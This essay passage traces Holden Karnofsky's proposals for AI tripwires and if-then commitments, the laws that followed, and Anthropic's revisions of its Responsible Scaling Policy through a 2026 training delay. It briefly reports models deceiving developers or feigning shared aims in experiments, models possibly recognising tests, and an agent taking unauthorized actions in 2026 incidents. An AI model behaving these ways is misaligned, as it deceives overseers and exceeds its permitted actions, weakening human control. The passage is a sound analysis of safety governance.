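The companies had given little explanation of how they chose their thresholds. In December 2024, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for choosing them. The threat should be plausible, hard to guard against and possibly near. It should also have either a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He offered six candidates, each an AI model able to do one of the following:

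- guide a novice to a chemical or biological weapon, as in the earlier paper;
- help a moderately resourced state build far more damaging chemical or biological weapons than it otherwise could;
- raise such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- make professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, far more effective per dollar;
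- automate or greatly accelerate research on AI itself.

He thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others, because the likely damage was hard to estimate and AI might help defenders as much as attackers. He suggested pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test anyone could realistically run within about a year. For the first tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire safe project as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passed, the company would have no practical way left to show it was safe and should assume it might well have crossed the tripwire.

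Six days later, Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defended companies for publishing such rough policies. The nuclear and drug industries can base their risk assessments on existing reactors and medicines, but AI companies were preparing for models that nobody had built. Careful research on those risks could take decades, and the companies were not going to wait. He therefore wanted them to develop safety policies the way they develop software, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws, and improving it. He thought critics should ask how often a company revised its policy and whether it resolved the questions it had left open, rather than complain that the first version lacked rigor. He admitted that the companies had done little by that standard so far and had published few revisions.

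One weakness of the comparison with software is that customers notice when a product gets worse and can go elsewhere, while most of the people a weaker safety policy endangers are not customers. Frequent revision improves a policy only if something pushes the revisions toward safety, and a company's commercial interests often push the other way. Karnofsky noted that many of the changes Anthropic made to its RSP in October 2024 gave the company more flexibility. Some of those changes may well have been improvements, but the number of revisions alone would not show that.

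### Escape clauses and moving thresholds

Karnofsky acknowledged that the science behind if-then commitments was new, that tests could probably never prove a model lacked a dangerous ability, and that the approach did not suit harms that build up through many small incidents. He also did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large profits. He still worried most that careful companies would keep their commitments while reckless ones rushed ahead.

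To reduce that danger, he proposed the escape clause he had suggested to Wiblin in 2023. A company could state that it "may cease adhering to these commitments" if a rival not following them "is close to building more capable models than ours". He hoped this situation was not imminent, because the developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments.

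METR's version, which Karnofsky cited, was much more demanding. A company could use the clause only if it believed that its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe, and work with the authorities on limits for every developer, including itself. Most companies would not want to say this, so they would have a strong reason to avoid needing the clause. Under Karnofsky's shorter wording, a company would only have to point to a strong competitor, which a frontier AI company nearly always has.

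In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, Karnofsky wrote that METR's clause had rested on too much optimism about how clearly tests would reveal the risks and how willing governments would be to act. He had come to think it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that is early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to persuade the world to respond. The clause depends on such a line, because a company cannot honestly announce an immediate catastrophic risk when its evidence is ambiguous.

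Critics also complain that the thresholds move once models reach them. In 2020, a cautious person might have wanted companies to pause if a model appeared to deceive its developers or only pretended to share their aims. Models have since done both in experiments, and development has continued.

The first policies left companies room to change their thresholds after an alarm. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024, it set a low bar, and if the model had cleared it, the company would have discussed "whether the model presents a true risk or the thresholds are too conservative". That is sensible if the early tests are meant to produce some false alarms, but it also lets a company change a threshold when it has the most to lose by keeping it. Limit evals would help because the company would have named its final test in advance, though it could still change that test too.

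### What reached the law

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. In his second December paper, he suggested that lawmakers could start by requiring companies to publish their risk management practices while letting the companies decide the details. California and New York have done roughly this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's RAISE Act will require them to implement, publish and follow such frameworks from January 1, 2027, and to report safety incidents.

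New York nearly went further. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments, and that the amendments became law in March 2026. The original text, which JD Supra quotes, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This resembles the "then" of an if-then commitment, with a court or regulator able to disagree with the company. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry objected and the final text was less demanding. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the bill with text similar to California's law.

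The European Union asks for more in its Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though they may choose another method. Under the Code's first safety commitment, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must adopt a framework to ensure that their models' "systemic" risks are acceptable. The Act's rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them by demanding information or by inspecting or recalling models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

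In his February 2026 post, Karnofsky judged that having something like an RSP had become a substantial part of the most promising regulation. But he did not think any regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain circumstances. A reader objected that the EU Code already did this, citing a measure that allows companies to proceed with developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Another critic thought if-then commitments had made no progress in American state or federal policy. This critic did not count the EU's law as an example either, because its duties apply from the start rather than once a model crosses a capability threshold.

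The first reader was right that the Code allows further development only if the risk is acceptable, so a company that followed it might have to stop developing a model. Karnofsky had a stronger case about specific safeguards, because each company writes its own framework and first judges whether its risks are acceptable. How much the EU rule adds to a voluntary RSP therefore depends on whether the Commission is willing to overrule a company that judges its own model safe enough.

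## Karnofsky at Anthropic, 2025–2026

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after advising it for a few months on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Work on the policy remained his main job. He reported to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and helped teams in different departments work out how to comply. This brought him much closer to daily decisions than his OpenAI board seat had. By February 2025 he was pushing to replace the policy.

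### Why he thought he could help from there

Karnofsky explained his approach in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours and again in February 2026. He thinks each safety improvement at a company lowers the risk from AI somewhat. Some other people who worry about AI think slight improvements hardly matter, because they consider disaster almost certain unless companies become far more careful than any of them plans to be. Karnofsky looks for measures that add the most safety for the least "business pain". Rivals can copy such measures, and he has found policymakers much readier to require something AI companies already do than something nobody has tried.

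He also disputes a common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off slowing down together but nobody dares to go first. If that were right, one company's promise to stop might reassure its rivals enough for them to stop too. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as a chance to overtake it. If Anthropic paused alone, it would then lose its position without slowing them.

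Karnofsky did not name these companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. One of his readers objected that a careful company stops being careful if it moves as fast as a reckless one to keep up. Even if Karnofsky is right about the rivals, that is only a reason for Anthropic not to promise to stop alone, and it does not settle how fast Anthropic should go.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also joined Anthropic, in November 2025, to help design the character of its model, Claude. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he expected his work there to help.

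### What the RSP changed inside the company

The clearest success Karnofsky reported was in resisting jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons, as the ASL-3 standard required. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky thinks they prioritized this work largely because of the RSP.

Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Someone had to decide who deserved an exemption, and the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Most of these people had other work to do. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal. He calls this a forcing function,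 meaning a public goal that makes a company work on safety because missing it would be embarrassing.

Anthropic (2026) also credits the RSP with these classifiers and says the company could afford the ASL-3 safeguards. Both accounts come from insiders, and neither can show what the company would have done without the policy. Karnofsky was unsure whether jailbreaks had deserved so much effort.

The effects on security were mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work faster and concentrated on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thought these limits were a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected many duller fixes that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

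Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed it should stop even a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the weights. On May 14, 2025, days before activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, from the threats the standard had to cover. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly (Anthropic, 2026).

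Anthropic called the revision minor, while critics thought the company had weakened a requirement just before it had to meet it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, listed among the policy's failures that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Karnofsky thinks that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but an if-then commitment is supposed to delay the model when the safeguards aren't ready, and Anthropic changed the safeguard requirements instead.

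Karnofsky thought the policy did the most harm at the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, which Anthropic had barely defined. Staff generally understood these levels to require protection against hackers working for states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need this protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in that time without drastically slowing or pausing development, potentially for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would come late.

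It also put pressure on Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. The judgments were getting harder even at a lower threshold. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become more subjective than it liked.

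### Version 3.0

Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP. Karnofsky had led its development. Anthropic had been using one list of thresholds and safeguards to describe what would make AI safe, to assess its own risks, and to motivate its staff. He separated these:

- **Industry-wide recommendations** describe what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have to do. A developer would have to make a convincing case that its risks were low, much as a drug company does for a regulator. Anthropic no longer implies that it will meet this standard alone.
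- **The Frontier Safety Roadmap** lists Anthropic's own goals, which are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal was to keep central records of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models.
- **Risk Reports**, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally. Outside experts must review them only once models become extremely capable, though Anthropic began trial reviews earlier.

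The biggest change was that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, alone if necessary, whenever safeguards fell behind. A narrower promise remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has a lead over its rivals, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has the lead. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

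Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no company could meet alone. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even an extensive laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, and stronger models appear before such studies finish. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought that would defeat the purpose.

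Karnofsky was more enthusiastic. He had come to think it was more difficult than he had supposed to write good commitments, which make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, and a bad commitment can get in the way of doing the right thing. People who find a rule unreasonable may obey its wording and ignore its purpose, or turn against safety work in general. He thought difficult but achievable goals would motivate staff better, just as a runner does better in a 5K by chasing a personal record than by chasing the world record.

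He also thought that a company that paused in early 2026 to raise the alarm would look "deluded" and probably make it easier for its rivals to recruit and raise money. He argued that a company that is winning a race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has dropped out. He accepted that a unilateral pause might someday be right and had written a private document about when, but he didn't trust himself to turn those circumstances into a rule. He also didn't want to wait until a model forced a decision, because other companies would then learn that commitments disappear as soon as they become inconvenient.

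These are good reasons to withdraw a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep, but weaker reasons to leave the assessment of risk to Anthropic. If the consequences of an honest answer had been distorting the company's judgment, it could have removed those consequences, as it did, or had someone else make the judgment. Karnofsky was wary of outside review because Anthropic had little experience with it and would have trouble answering an unreasonable reviewer without revealing secrets. He admitted that the review requirement should ideally start at a lower level of capability.

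Later revisions moved slightly in that direction but did not restore the old commitment. In April 2026, version 3.1 stated more clearly that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

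### The argument over broken promises

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic's staff had said about the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. thezvi reprinted an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had scolded a critic for finding it unclear when the company would pause, and had pointed to a passage in the policy that committed Anthropic to pause when its safety procedures fell behind. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger answered that he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and that Anthropic could still change them.

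Drake Thomas, another employee, supported version 3.0 but thought that many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. Both Thomas and Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements they had found consistent.

The commenter aysja argued that the conditional pause was the main reason many people had supported RSPs, and that some had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had relied on it. Thomas thought the RSP had played some part in recruiting people concerned about safety, but that an earlier impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more.

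Karnofsky replied that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted RSPs to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He added that in his writing he had always looked to regulation to bring about change and had generally discussed escape clauses. That is a fair account of his record, since he had proposed such a clause as early as July 2023.

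It is a weaker defense of Anthropic, whose old escape clause was narrower. Under version 2.2, thezvi noted, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and invest heavily in urging the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross such a threshold without that protection before any rival does, after whatever delay its lead allows.

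Other critics doubted that voluntary reports would stop anything. One of Karnofsky's readers could not imagine an outside evaluator telling Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model and Anthropic obeying. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparency but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows too gradually to set off an alarm.

Karnofsky agreed that nothing in the policy forces Anthropic to write a good report or set a difficult goal. He expected pressure from outsiders who compare what companies publish, and from employees who don't want to miss a public target. He also thought that a company with no real interest in safety would have abandoned the old commitments as soon as they became a burden.

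The early results give him some support. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two Roadmap goals, though one was only to launch some ambitious security research. A more demanding goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that could match everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it achieved this on October 6, almost three months early, after starting with only "moderate confidence". Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result. It also assesses the danger it poses. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

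I.M.J. McInnis, another reader, complained that Karnofsky treated the lack of political will as an external fact when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped create it by disparaging the idea of a pause. Anthropic has since moved partway toward McInnis's position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October Roadmap included plans for a policy framework on the pace of research.

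### The conflict of interest

One reader was astonished that people wrote so much about version 3.0 without mentioning money. Karnofsky stood to gain from Anthropic's success, through an interest he had disclosed in 2023, while he led the removal of what could have become the company's most expensive safety commitment.

His consistency does not remove the doubt, because he already had this conflict of interest when he first suggested an escape clause. But the conflict doesn't show that he was wrong. Habryka, who severely criticized how Anthropic had presented the RSP, also thought the old version was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he still wanted the company to stop building more powerful models.

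Karnofsky wants Anthropic's external reviewers to hold no equity in the company and to have no connections that could look like a conflict of interest, a standard he would not meet himself. His role in version 3.0 is therefore a good argument for starting mandatory outside review sooner.

### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic delayed training its next model anyway. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of Anthropic's model weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing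 its models to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones.

The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that other research and development can continue. Customers kept access to existing models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models, while IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) mentions only that it postponed some product launches.

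Anthropic had already stopped some training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that it paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. This was close to an if-then commitment, except that Anthropic set the conditions after the incidents.

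Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier AI company would unilaterally pause or slow development by a significant amount "on the basis of this sort of policy". Taken literally, his forecast still holds, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented Anthropic's actions as first steps toward voluntarily following the legislation he was proposing. Six weeks is also short compared with the years Karnofsky thought ASL-4 security might take. Version 3.0 had removed most of what could require Anthropic to pause, so the company was unlikely to provide a counterexample.

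The delay fits less well with Karnofsky's reasons for the forecast. He had expected that a company that paused would look foolish and help its rivals, yet within a few months both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, and Amodei was asking others to slow down too. Karnofsky had allowed that the political environment might change, and pressure on AI companies had grown since February. He could also point out that Anthropic slowed down without a rule requiring it to, as he had said a flexible company might.

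The test was not severe, because Anthropic could afford to wait. Less than two weeks earlier, it had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong about the company if it paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". A six-week delay to one stage of one model probably doesn't meet that description. If the security work is unfinished in January and Anthropic waits again while its rivals train stronger models, that would be much better evidence that a frontier company will accept a serious loss for safety.
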